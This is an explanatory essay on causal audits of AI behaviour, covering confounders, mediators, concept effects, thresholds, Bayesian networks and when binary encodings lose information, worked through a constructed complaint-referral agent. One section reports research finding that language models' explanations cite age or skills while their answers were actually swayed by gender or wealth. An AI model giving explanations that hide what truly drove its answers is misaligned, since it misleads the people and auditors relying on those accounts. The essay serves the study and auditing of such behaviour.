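# Binary and graded concepts in causal audits of AI behaviour

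## What a causal audit of AI behaviour measures

In an AI audit, a qualified party gathers evidence about an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and reports whether claims about the system are true and whether it meets some standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing went into training a model, and evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of systems and the organisations that run them. The audits it proposes cover whole companies, including their governance records and interviews with staff. A causal audit is a much narrower kind of evaluation, in which the auditor tries to find out what makes one behaviour of one system more or less frequent.

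The candidate causes are usually concepts that people already use when they argue about risk. A concept variable is a human-readable property of a case, an input or a system's internal state that the auditor treats as a variable, such as the severity of a risk or the presence of human oversight. Its concept states are the values it can take in the analysis, very often just present and absent. This simplifies many concepts, since risks vary in severity and oversight varies in strictness. Whether the simplification is harmful depends on what the audit is supposed to measure.

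### The referral agent

In a constructed example, a company uses an AI agent, a language model that reads files and acts on them, to handle complaints. Each complaint has a severity rating from 0 (trivial) to 9 (grave). The agent either decides a complaint itself or refers it to a human. An auditor wants to know whether a complaint's severity causes the agent to refer it.

The cheap way to find out is to read the logs. Suppose the agent referred 62% of the cases rated 8 and 18% of the cases rated 2. That is a gap of 44 percentage points, and it is tempting to call it the effect of severity. But the cases come from two offices, a hospital and a town hall. The hospital sent 80% of the cases rated 8 and only 20% of those rated 2, and its staff add a line to every file asking for human review. Here are the same (constructed) logs by office:

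| Office | Referred at severity 2 | Referred at severity 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 50% | 70% |
| Town hall | 10% | 30% |

The gap within each office is 20 points. The other 24 arise because the hospital sends graver cases and also asks for review. The office is a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the behaviour. A regulator who attributed all 44 points to caution about grave cases would expect the same gap at a third office whose files contain no request for review, but if that office resembled the town hall, the gap there would be 20 points.

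The auditor wants to know the referral rate that results from setting severity to a value and leaving the other causes of referral as they were. Setting severity to 8 is written do(S = 8), to distinguish it from observing that S is 8. If each office supplies half of the cases and nothing else confounds the comparison, setting severity to 8 in every case gives a referral rate of 50%, and setting it to 2 gives 30%.

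The company's intake software also flags severe cases as "urgent", and the agent refers flagged cases more often. The flag is a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on the behaviour. If moving severity from 2 to 8 raises referrals by only 8 points with the flag switched off, then the other 12 of the 20 points came through the flag, provided that the flag adds the same amount at every severity. An auditor is right to hold the office fixed, but one who holds the flag fixed too, out of habit, misses those 12 points.

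A causal graph records all this as arrows from causes to effects:

- office → severity
- office → referral
- severity → referral
- severity → urgent flag → referral

This graph describes the world in which the agent works, but one can also draw a graph of the model's own processing. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) draws one with arrows from the text to the concepts that the model perceives in it, and from those concepts to the prediction. The two graphs can differ. For example, severity could cause the intake software to set the flag, while the model infers severity mainly from the flag.

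The last term is the estimand, the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. One example is the change in the referral rate when severity goes from 2 to 8, averaged over last year's cases, with the flag allowed to change in response. "Does severity matter?" is not an estimand because it doesn't specify a quantity. The change in the example is 20 points, but with the flag off it is 8, and for a single case it could be anything. Two auditors using different estimands can therefore report different numbers for "the effect of severity" and both be right.

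### The causal concept effect

The standard estimand for concepts has its origin in image recognition. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the effect of a binary concept C on a model's output Y as

$$\text{CaCE} = E[Y \mid do(C = 1)] - E[Y \mid do(C = 0)]$$

where E is the average over cases. Statisticians had long known the quantity as the average treatment effect, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this; the new part was to treat a human-readable concept as the treatment and a trained model's output as the outcome.

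They were concerned about confounders. Photographs with bicycles tend to have cars in them too, so a method based on correlation can identify "car" as a reason for the label "bicycle" even when erasing the cars doesn't change the label. They demonstrated this problem with a network trained to classify pictures of single bars as horizontal or vertical. In the training pictures, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Given enough examples, the network still learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar didn't change the network's output, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero, but TCAV, an established method based on correlation, gave colour a score of 1.0.

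Goyal and colleagues assumed "for simplicity" that a concept has two states, but in the same paper they extended the definition to any pair of values a and b. In the referral example, the 20 points are the effect for the pair 8 and 2. One of the paper's sample concepts, though, is "brightness above some threshold", a graded quantity already split in two.

### Measuring the effect on a language model

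Editing text is easier than removing a car from a photograph, because a second language model can do the rewriting. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) used such rewrites to test whether models' explanations of their answers name the factors that influenced those answers. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compared a man and a woman applying for a nursing job and picked the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model picked the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

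The full procedure goes like this. An auxiliary model (GPT-4o in their experiments) lists the concepts in a question, with the current value of each and plausible alternatives. It then rewrites the question so that one concept takes an alternative value and the rest stays put, or so that a reader can no longer tell the value at all. The model under test answers every version 50 times. For a question x and a concept C, the effect is

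$$CE(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|} \sum_{c'} D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

The sum runs over the alternative values c′, and |ℂ′| is the number of those values. D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution of answers differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Because 50 answers give a noisy estimate, Matton and colleagues also fit a statistical model that pools information across questions with similar concepts.

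Two features of this formula matter for a graded concept. Divergence has no sign, so it shows that severity changed the answers but not whether referrals went up or down. The formula also averages over all the alternatives, so for a case rated 3 it would combine the effects of changing the rating to 4 and to 9 into one number.

The experiments covered 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was generally incompetent. For GPT-4o, the men's wealth had an effect of 0.64, but the model's explanations never mentioned wealth. The tasks the men were doing had an effect of only 0.03, and the explanations always mentioned them. Across the stereotype questions, the correlation between effects and mentions was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o.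 The 90% intervals are wide (0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the evidence for this ranking of the models is weak. On the medical questions the correlations were lower, from 0.30 to 0.50.

These models are now old, but the procedure is still in use. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses prompts to get the current value of each concept and one alternative, so every concept has two states. Matton and colleagues also ended up with two states on the medical questions, because there they only removed information. They could not judge what a small change of value would mean, such as a change from 30 to 35 in a measure of how well the heart pumps.

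Rewriting a text to change a concept also changes its wording, and the wording alone can account for the whole measured effect. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased a sentence in each question, the answer changed in 14.1%, and chance could easily produce the difference between the two rates. When they re-examined an earlier study of medical models against this kind of baseline, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. They still found a clear gender bias on a task of guessing occupations from short biographies. An auditor of the referral agent should therefore paraphrase some files without changing severity and count how often the decision changes.

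### Checking the estimates

Paraphrasing shows how much noise there is, but checking whether an estimated effect is right requires cases where the right answer is known. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) builds such cases from explicit causal models for three tasks: screening CVs, diagnosing a disease from a forum post, and predicting whether a nurse will experience violence at work. In the CV model, for instance, gender influences education, education influences work experience, and both influence the candidate's quality. The equations and some random noise produce a set of concept values, which GPT-4o turns into a text, following a template and an invented persona.

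The researchers make a counterfactual by changing one concept while keeping the noise, the template and the persona the same. They use the equations to update everything that depends on that concept, then have GPT-4o write the text again with its randomness turned off. The result is a structural counterfactual, which describes what the same case would have been if that concept had been different. The reference effect is the change in the tested model's prediction between the two texts. Each task has about 930 to 1,320 such pairs.

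Toker and colleagues then compared eight explanation methods on five models. Their error measure is zero for a perfect estimate. A second score, with a maximum of 1, measures how often a method correctly ranks the effects of two changes.

| How the effect was estimated | Error | Correct ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Matching to an existing similar text, with a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
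| Rewriting the text with a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the model's internal representation (disease task only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

An ordering score of 0.49 is about what guessing would give, which should worry anyone who relies on rewriting. Earlier work ranked rewriting first, but it used human-edited restaurant reviews as the reference. Toker and colleagues argue that language models did well there because they edit the way people do.

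Part of the error could come from a mismatch of estimands, because the reference effects let mediators vary, while an editor told to change one thing may hold them fixed. The evidence on this is inconsistent. Toker and colleagues tried four editing instructions on the CV task and describe the one that fixes confounders and lets mediators vary as the best. In their table of averages, however, the instruction to fix every other concept does slightly better (an error of 0.54 against 0.57).

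The reference also contains unintended changes. In one printed pair, only the nurse's gender and department are meant to change, but the nurse's training changes as well. The first version of the nurse trained as a registered nurse before becoming a licensed practical nurse, while the second trained as a practical nurse from the start. Yang and colleagues warn about this kind of incidental variation.

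### Which concepts come in degrees

A binary variable has two states. An ordinal variable has ordered levels with no fixed distance between them, and a continuous variable can take any value on a scale. The LIBERTy datasets contain the first two kinds, plus continuous quantities cut into bands. They record volunteering as yes or no, and a symptom as absent, mild or strong. Work experience is divided into bands of 2–5, 6–10 and 11–25 years, the last far wider than the first.

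Giving a concept more than two states does not necessarily capture degree. In the graphs of Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues, the state of the concept "headache" is the set of diagnoses that the model treats it as supporting, so three diseases give eight possible states. But a mild headache and a blinding one share a state if the model treats both as evidence for only migraine.

"Governance variable" here means a concept variable that rules or oversight decisions refer to. Six of them come up again and again, and most are graded:

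| Variable | Natural form | For the referral agent |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of risk | Ordered levels | The rating from 0 to 9 |
| Human oversight | Several graded parts | The share of decisions that a person reviews |
| Autonomy | Ordered levels | Drafts a decision, acts after approval, or acts alone |
| Authorisation | Two states for a single action; the scope varies | Whether it may close this kind of case |
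| Training compute | Continuous | Arithmetic operations spent on training its model |
| Disparity between groups | Continuous | The gap in referral rates between older and younger complainants |

Authorisation is the best candidate for a binary concept, at least for a single action at a single moment. Oversight is harder to classify as binary or graded, because a person may review every decision and still lack the power to overturn any of them.

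The variables also differ in how an auditor can intervene on them. An auditor can change the severity described in a file by rewriting the file, but changing the amount of computing that went into a model requires training another model. Disparity is normally an outcome that an audit measures, although it can become a cause, for example when a large gap triggers a review.

### Three things called a threshold

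Graded variables attract the word "threshold", and it has at least three meanings that are easy to run together.

A cut-point is the value at which an analyst splits a graded variable. The auditor of the referral agent might call cases rated 5 or more "severe" and the rest "not severe". This is a choice about how to record severity, and another auditor could choose 6 for the same cases.

An official cut-off is a value at which a law, rule or company policy changes what is required. For example, the company's policy might require the agent to refer every case rated 7 or higher.

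A behavioural threshold is a value at which the system's behaviour changes sharply, regardless of where anyone has set a cutoff. The auditor has to find it by experiment, and it may not exist. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, looked for such changes in image classifiers by darkening an animal's fur step by step. Two networks trained on data in which fur colour correlated with species switched between "cat" and "dog" along the way. A network trained on unbiased data predicted "dog" throughout, though its score for "cat" rose gradually. They also point out that a response can reverse direction. For example, an age classifier's estimate might rise as a young person's hair goes from brown to grey, then fall as it goes white, since some young people bleach their hair.

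To see any of this, an auditor needs a response curve, which shows the rate of the behaviour at each value to which the auditor sets the cause. Suppose the referral agent's curve stays near 30% up to severity 3 and near 50% from severity 4 upward. Its behavioural threshold is then 4, while the analyst's cut-point is 5 and the official cut-off is 7. An auditor who reported only that the agent refers "severe" cases more often would be correct but would leave out that the agent still decides about half of the cases rated 7, 8 and 9 by itself, although the policy doesn't allow it to decide any of them.

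## Why auditors record concepts as present or absent

The company's policy requires the referral agent to send every case rated 7 or higher to a human. The agent breaks the policy if it decides any such case itself, whether the case is rated 7 or 9. An auditor who only has to count breaches therefore just needs to record whether each case's severity was 7 or higher. Many other audit questions also have two possible answers, such as whether an employee had the authority to approve an action or whether an applicant meets a statutory condition.

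However, this supports a yes-or-no finding more than a yes-or-no record. An auditor who keeps the ratings can count the breaches under the present policy and also under a threshold of 6, if the company were to adopt one. The second count is impossible if the auditor recorded only whether each rating was 7 or higher. The better arguments for storing two states concern the steps between the record and the finding, when people have to check the concepts and a model has to combine them.

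### Claims that a reviewer can contest

If an automated system refuses someone a benefit because "You have not paid enough contributions", the applicant can dispute that with payslips. A reason such as "Your contribution record scored 0.62" is much harder to dispute, because the applicant would first have to find out how the office built the scale and how much each point counts.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes the Glassbox Framework, an architecture for this kind of dispute. It puts a Bayesian network between a language model and the decision. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables connected by arrows, in which each variable has a table that gives the probability of its states for every combination of its parents' states. Domain experts or legal authorities choose the variables and arrows in advance. The language model reads the applicant's file and proposes a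 state for each variable, and the network computes the probability that the applicant is eligible.

Leonelli calls the step from text to variables the semantic translation interface. A declaration of unemployment, a description of how someone spends the day and a pattern of bank payments may all be evidence about employment status, and the interface has to turn each into a value of the same discrete variable. In a hypothetical example, the language model assigns a high probability to the applicant being unemployed but also detects weak signs of regular income. The network flags the conflict, so the language model rechecks the bank statements and employer references and concludes that there is no such income. The final trace lists a probability for each condition, including 0.97 for residency and 0.88 for the contribution record, and a probability of 0.87 for eligibility. An applicant who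 disagrees can challenge the evidence for the contribution record without disputing the rest.

The contribution record also shows what the encoding drops. The file confirms 18 months of contributions, but 0.88 is only the probability of a state, so someone with 18 years of contributions could get the same entry. Leonelli concedes that some concepts do not suit this encoding, either because they are continuous or because no category captures their normative meaning.

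The proposal keeps the language model's uncertainty. Each reading of the file enters the network as virtual evidence, a likelihood ratio that shifts the probability of a state without making it certain. In a constructed example, 20% of applicants are unemployed, and the model's reading is nine times as likely for an unemployed applicant as for an employed one. The reading raises the probability of unemployment from 20% to 69%, whereas treating it as certain would raise the probability to 100%. How to obtain this ratio from a language model is an open problem. Leonelli presents the framework as a research direction, so its advantage for applicants has been argued but not demonstrated.

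Yu and Zhao (2026) report results for a smaller system that uses binary concepts to locate errors. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, they train a small text classifier to imitate a large language model (LLaMA-3-70B). The large model first lists the binary concepts that a human annotator would check and identifies the earlier concepts each one depends on. For a restaurant review, it might judge the food and the service, combine those judgements into an overall impression, and label the review from that. The small classifier has a separate predictor for each concept, and the predictors are connected in the same way as the concepts.

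Because Yu and Zhao have the large model's separate answer to every yes-or-no question, they can find which predictor caused a wrong label. They first correct the answers a predictor receives from its parents and recompute the label, then correct the predictor's own answer as well and recompute it again. The drop in error between the two runs is the error that this predictor adds by itself, and they retrain only the predictors with the largest drops. On all eight benchmarks, removing this targeted retraining reduced accuracy more than removing any other component they tested.

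They also compared the graph with a classifier whose binary concepts have no links between them, and with one that predicts the label straight from the text. These are four of the eight benchmarks, with accuracy in per cent:

| Benchmark | Linked concepts | Unlinked concepts | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 68.4 | 65.7 | 63.2 |
| MIMIC-III (clinical records) | 89.3 | 86.1 | 84.0 |
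| Yelp (reviews) | 95.6 | 94.7 | 94.0 |
| GoEmotions (emotions in short texts) | 31.9 | 30.8 | 30.0 |

Binary concepts carry useful information here, since even the version with unlinked concepts beats the classifier without concepts on every benchmark. But no version uses graded concepts, so the experiment can't show how much is lost by allowing only two states. Yu and Zhao acknowledge as a limit that the system has to express the intensity of an emotion or the severity of a clinical finding in binary concepts. This limit matters in practice because two of their benchmarks are about emotions and clinical records.

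Yu and Zhao drop any concept whose entropy is close to one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no variable, to remove concepts that the large model answers almost at random. If they measure entropy over the sample of texts, as their notation suggests, this filter would also drop concepts that really are present in about half of the texts, including graded concepts split at their median.

### Small tables and complete searches

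Adding states to concepts quickly increases the number of probabilities a Bayesian network has to specify. Each variable has one row of probabilities for every combination of its parents' states, so a variable with five two-state parents has 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 rows. The table below shows how the number of rows grows with more states, and how many different cases 12 concepts can describe.

| States per concept | Rows for a node with 5 parents | Possible cases with 12 concepts |
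|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 243 | 531,441 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 244,140,625 |
| 8 | 32,768 | 68,719,476,736 |

An auditor with 1,000 logged cases has about 31 per row on average if the concepts are binary. If each concept has five states, at least 2,125 of the 3,125 rows have no cases. Experts who fill in the five-state table by hand would have to invent most of the probabilities.

This is a strong argument against filling in a large table row by row, but an auditor can use a graded variable in other ways. A formula that treats severity as a number can describe a steady trend with a single slope, however many levels the rating has. The auditor then has to assume that the trend is steady, which a table doesn't require.

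When there are few possible cases, a computer can also check all of them. Li (2026), in *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations*, uses this to study decisions that later evidence can overturn. In Li's example, a lender approves an applicant with a stable income and low debt. If the lender learns of a recent default, it rejects the application, but a verified guarantor restores the approval. Li looks for the smallest set of early disclosures that guarantees the approval whatever else is revealed later, and calls this set a robust core.

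Four yes-or-no fields allow only 16 records, few enough to find the core by hand. Income and debt are not enough, because a default would overturn the approval. Income, debt and a guarantor are enough, because the only remaining field is default, and the approval stands even if there is one. Without any one of these three, approval is no longer guaranteed, so the core has three fields.

Li did the same by computer for decision trees trained on credit, income and breast cancer data. With 12 fields, the median core had between two and four fields, depending on the dataset, and no core had more than five. These figures cover every accepted record among the 4,096, so no unusual combination was missed. The general problem is much harder. Li proves that deciding whether an accepted record has a core of a given size is among the hardest problems in a class believed to be harder than NP, and constructs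 cases in which the core contains half the fields.

However, the guarantee holds for the simplified classifier. Li gives each feature one bit and acknowledges that this loses information. For example, if "low debt" means less than 30% of income, debts of 5% and 29% produce the same record, so searching the records cannot show whether a lender treats them differently.

The encoding also gives "absent" two meanings. A field is 1 when someone has disclosed a particular piece of evidence, so a 0 for "recent default" covers both an applicant with a clean history and one whose history nobody has looked at. Separate fields for "default" and "no default" would distinguish them, but Li leaves these out of the exact experiments because they enlarge the structure the computer must search. An ordinary audit can have the same ambiguity. "Human oversight: absent" might mean that nobody reviewed the agent's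 decisions, or only that the auditor found no record of a review.

### Claims about events

Recording a concept as present or absent is convenient for people and computers. Arguably, a claim about a binary event can also be a better causal claim than one about an exact value.

Suppose the referral agent wrongly closes 1 in 10,000 complaints, and one of the wrongly closed complaints had a 214-page file. The auditor can use new cases to test the claim that files of 200 pages or more cause such errors. The claim that a file of exactly 214 pages caused the error is not much use, because the auditor may never see another file of that length.

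Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, develop this idea. They turn a cause X and an effect Y into the events X ≥ x and Y ≥ y, where x and y are the values that occurred, and measure how well the first explains the second:

$$\text{explanation score} = 1 - \frac{\log P(Y \ge y \mid do(X \ge x))}{\log P(Y \ge y)}$$

The score is 1 if the cause makes the effect certain and 0 if it makes no difference. For the agent, the effect is the wrongful closure. If giving the agent a file of 200 pages or more raises the probability of that error from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The logarithm makes this score high because the cause turns a nearly impossible event into an occasional one, even though the agent still handles nine out of ten long files correctly.

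The score measures whether typical values from x upward have the effect, which Haghighat and Janzing consider more robust than a statement about one value. It also lets a reviewer test an explanation link by link. Haghighat and Janzing asked a language model how an imaginary American might have become homeless, and it produced a chain from poorly treated schizophrenia to job loss, eviction, the absence of family support, and long-term homelessness. In separate conversations, the same model estimated the probabilities of the four links at 0.55, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.2, and the overall probability of long-term homelessness at 0.0005. The whole chain scores only 0.29. The link from eviction to missing family support is plausibly the weakest, because in the story the man's sibling had broken off contact after a threatening incident during a psychotic episode. Haghighat and Janzing suggest adding an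 arrow from the illness. They also warn that a high score wouldn't prove the graph true, and in this test every number came from the model that had generated the story.

Haghighat and Janzing acknowledge several problems with binary events. Setting X ≥ x to "false" is ambiguous. If the threshold is 200 pages, a file of 199 pages and a file of two pages both qualify, yet the agent may handle the 199-page file much like one of 200. Haghighat and Janzing resolve this by drawing a value at random from those that naturally occur on the chosen side of the threshold, so the result depends on the mix of cases. Making variables binary can also break independences that the causal graph implies. In a chain from X<sub>1</sub> through X<sub>2</sub> to X<sub>3</sub>, X<sub>1</sub> gives no further information about X<sub>3</sub> once we know X<sub>2</sub> exactly, but it may if we know only whether X<sub>2</sub>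 was high.

The approach works best when increasing the cause makes the effect more likely at every level of the cause. If Y rises and falls like a sine wave as X increases, "Y is large because X is large" is a bad explanation, and Haghighat and Janzing would replace X with a feature that has a steady relation to Y. An auditor needs to know something about how Y responds to X before choosing that feature.

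### Probability is not degree

The Digital Consciousness Model shows why putting a probability on a binary concept does not recover the degrees lost by recording it as present or absent. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, built it to weigh the evidence that AI systems and animals are conscious. It has 206 indicators, such as whether a system maintains representations of itself. These are evidence for 20 broader features, such as intelligence, which count for or against consciousness according to 13 views of what consciousness is.

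Within one run of the model, every variable is either present or absent. For a trait that comes in degrees, "present" means present enough to count as evidence. The experts, however, give graded answers, stating how confident they are that a system has each indicator. If their average for an indicator is 0.8, the computer sets it to present in about 80% of the runs and absent in the rest. Each run yields a probability that the system is conscious, and Shiller and colleagues average these probabilities over hundreds of runs, so the result reflects the experts' uncertainty about the indicators.

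Shiller and colleagues gave every system a starting probability of 1/6 and weighted the 13 views by how plausible experts found them. The median result was 0.08 for language models of 2024, 0.49 for chickens, 0.85 for humans and 0.006 for ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. These values depend heavily on the starting probability. Shiller and colleagues don't endorse them as the real probabilities and put more trust in the comparisons between systems.

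Auditors chose binary variables because the relations between continuous ones are hard to specify and take a lot of computation. A link between two binary variables requires two probabilities that the child is present, one for when the parent is present and one for when the parent is absent. Even with only four levels for each variable, the same link requires twelve numbers.

Shiller and colleagues write that sampling from the experts' credences reconstructs the continuous nature of the traits. This is only partly right, because a credence measures how sure the experts are that a system has a trait, not how much of the trait it has. For example, experts might assess two hypothetical systems for flexibility. They know system A is either highly flexible or completely inflexible, and find both equally likely. They know system B is moderately flexible, but half of them think this is enough to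 count as flexible and half don't. The average credence is 0.5 for both systems.

Suppose that high flexibility multiplies the odds of consciousness by 5, inflexibility multiplies them by 0.2, and moderate flexibility doesn't change them. If the starting probability is 1/6, it rises to 0.50 for a highly flexible system and falls to 0.04 for an inflexible one. A model with all three levels gives system A the average of these, 0.27, and leaves system B at 0.17. The binary model records flexibility as present in half of the runs for both systems, so both get 0.27. This correctly reflects the uncertainty about system A, but it also treats system B's flexibility as uncertain when it is known to be moderate.

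Shiller and colleagues note that an expert's credence about a graded indicator may partly reflect the degree of it that the expert expects, as well as the probability that it is present. An answer of 0.8 could then mean "very probably" to one expert and "to a large extent" to another, and no later calculation can separate the two meanings.

Drawing each indicator independently distorts the results further. If experts give indicator A a probability of 0.8 and indicator B a probability of 0.9, both are absent in only 2% of the runs. But if A occurs only in systems that have B, both should be absent in 10%. The runs then include too few cases in which many indicators are absent together.

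Shiller and colleagues accept that recording traits only as present or absent loses information, and they suggest trying absent, low, medium and high in future work. The closest thing to a test so far used fewer categories for the strength of evidence, rather than more for the traits. The direction of the results stayed the same, but they were much more moderate for the systems whose probabilities had moved the most.

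### More states without degrees

In the graphs of Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues, a concept has one state for every set of classes that the language model might take it to support. This makes 2<sup>k</sup> states for k classes, so "headache" has eight states because there are three classes. When the model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, each concept has four. The empty set means that the concept is absent or irrelevant, and the full set means that it is present but doesn't help the model choose between the classes.

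The states between absent and present have no natural order. A headache that supports only a diagnosis of migraine is neither more nor less of a headache than one that supports only sinusitis. The numbers that stand for these states in the data are just labels, so averaging them is meaningless.

The method has instructions called MORE and LESS, but they add a class to the set or remove one. In one example, a patient has a strong headache that gets worse in the light, and the model treats the light sensitivity as a sign of migraine. To follow the LESS instruction, the model rewrites the text so that it no longer mentions light.

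These states record what the model treats the concept as evidence for, which "present" and "absent" would miss. But with three diseases, a node with five such parents would need a table of 32,768 rows, about ten times as many as five ordered levels would require.

They also leave much of the model's behaviour unexplained. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict each model's diagnosis from the concepts with arrows pointing to it in the graph. Its accuracy was between 0.63 and 0.67 for the three models, compared with an average of 0.56 to 0.61 for other sets of concepts and 0.33 for guessing. The graph's concepts were better predictors than most, but the classifier still got about a third of the diagnoses wrong. Recording concepts without degrees may be part of the reason, but missing concepts could also explain the errors, as could mistakes by the language model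 that labels the texts, rewrites them and judges its own rewrites.

For the referral agent, the same encoding would record whether the model treats a complaint's severity as a reason to refer it, a reason to decide it alone, both or neither. Cases rated 7 and 9 could then share a state, as the mild headache and the blinding one do.

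## Deciding whether two states are enough

If the referral agent has the same referral rate when severity is set to 7 as when it is set to 9, an auditor studying referral rates can merge the two ratings into one state and lose no information. The auditor can test this by experiment before coding anything, without settling whether severity is "really" graded.

### The condition for a lossless state

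A state is lossless if every value in it gives the same distribution of behaviour under intervention. Let X be the graded variable, Y the behaviour, and τ (tau) the rule that assigns each value of X to a state. For any two values x and x′, the condition is

$$\tau(x) = \tau(x') \;\Rightarrow\; P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = P(Y \mid do(X = x'))$$

If the rule puts two values of X in the same state, the probability of each possible behaviour must be the same whichever of the two values X is set to.

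In a constructed example, an agent pays invoices. It refers every payment above 10,000 euros to a human and makes the others itself. Payments are spread evenly between 0 and 20,000 euros. With a cut-point at 10,000, the agent refers none of the "low" payments and all of the "high" ones, so both states are lossless. With a cut-point at 5,000, the "high" state runs from 5,000 to 20,000, and the auditor would report a referral rate of 67% for it. But no payment has a 67% chance of referral. The agent never refers a payment of 6,000 euros and always refers one of 15,000.

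The 67% also depends on which payments the agent happens to receive. The rate for a state is an average over the values in it:

$$P(Y \mid do(\text{state})) = \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{state}} w(x)\, P(Y \mid do(X = x))$$

Here w(x) is the share of the state's cases with value x. If the probabilities are all equal, the weights don't matter and the result holds for any client. If the probabilities differ, the same agent can produce almost any figure. For a client whose payments are uniform between 5,000 and 12,500 euros, the referral rate for "high" payments would be 33%.

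Although a sum of money is a graded variable, two states are enough here for referrals, provided the cut-point is in the right place. If the agent also writes a justification that gets longer as the amount rises, the cut-point at 10,000 loses no information about referral but does lose information about the length of the justification. For the complaints agent, a cut-point at its behavioural threshold of 4 would lose very little. The analyst's cut-point of 5 loses more, because it puts a rating with a 50% rate into the same state as four ratings with a 30% rate.

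Equal rates don't guarantee that individual decisions stay the same. Suppose the agent refers complaints with severity 7 only if they arrived in the morning, and those with severity 9 only if they arrived in the afternoon. If half of the complaints arrive in the morning, both rates are 50%, although changing the severity from 7 to 9 reverses every decision. Merging the two ratings wouldn't affect a report on the overall rate, but it would hide why the agent referred a particular complaint. The rates would also differ if more complaints arrived in the afternoon than in the morning.

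Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, rule this out with a stricter requirement called the abstract invariance condition. Two values may share a state only if replacing one with the other never changes the state of anything downstream, whatever the background circumstances of the case. An auditor can rarely verify this, because nobody knows all the background circumstances. The condition on rates is testable and is the one to use for claims about rates, but the auditor should check it separately for each office or other group that might respond differently.

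### Asking the question at two levels

The general theory behind this condition is causal abstraction, which studies when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a philosophers' example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. A detailed model lists shades such as crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, while a simple one has only red and blue. Changing the object from crimson to cyan stops the pecking in the detailed model, as does changing it from red to blue in the simple one. The simple model correctly predicts the effect of every such change because the bird ignores the difference between crimson and scarlet.

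The requirement fits in one line:

$$\tau(\mathcal{M}_L(Q)) = \mathcal{M}_H(\tau(Q))$$

M<sub>L</sub> is the detailed (low-level) model, M<sub>H</sub> is the simple (high-level) one, Q is a causal question, and τ translates from the detailed vocabulary into the simple one. On the left, the auditor uses the detailed model to work out what happens if the payment is 15,000 euros, then translates the answer. On the right, the auditor first translates the question into "what happens if the payment is high?" and then uses the simple model to answer it. The two answers must match. With a cut-point at 5,000 euros, no simple model can meet this requirement, however well an analyst fits it, because payments of 6,000 and 15,000 euros become the same question on the right but have opposite answers on the left.

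Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that a simplification of this kind consists of dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values of a variable. Splitting severity at a cut-point only merges values. A label such as "strong oversight" also merges variables, which causes a different problem.

Exact agreement is a strict requirement for a real system. Mossé and colleagues suggest a looser standard, which accepts a merger if the average effect of the merged values is very close to almost all of their individual effects. Allowing exceptions is risky in an audit. Suppose the referral rates for severities 5 to 9 are 50%, 51%, 49%, 50% and 80%. Four of the five are within 7 points of the 56% average, but the exception is severity 9, the gravest rating and probably the one the regulator cares about most. A limit on the largest difference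 in effect between any two values in a state is safer.

The auditor also needs enough cases to apply such a limit. If the agent refers about half of 100 files at severity 7 and about half of another 100 at severity 9, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 14 points in each direction, which is compatible with no difference or a fairly large one. Failing to find a significant difference is therefore a poor reason to merge two values. The auditor needs about 770 files at each rating to narrow the interval to 5 points in each direction, or fewer if they rewrite the same files for use at both ratings.

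### When a state does lose information

Many analysts will use a lossy state anyway, because it is all they have or because a graded variable is impractical. Xia and Bareinboim point out that people usually assume the invariance condition without being able to check it, and that any method that compresses data is likely to violate it. They work out what a causal claim about a lossy state can still mean.

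In one example, an insurance customer can have an expensive plan or one of two cheap plans, A and B. The insurer approves 90% of claims under plan A and 10% under plan B. Two companies sell both cheap plans, but the first sells A four times as often as B, and the second does the reverse. The approval rate for someone given a cheap plan therefore depends on the mix of A and B. It would be 74% with the first company's mix and 26% with the second's.

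Xia and Bareinboim interpret "give someone a cheap plan" as a random draw from the cheap plans, in the proportions in which that person's company sells them. This gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second. The overall rate is 0.596 if 70% of customers are with the first company and 0.50 if the companies have equal shares, even though the plans are the same.

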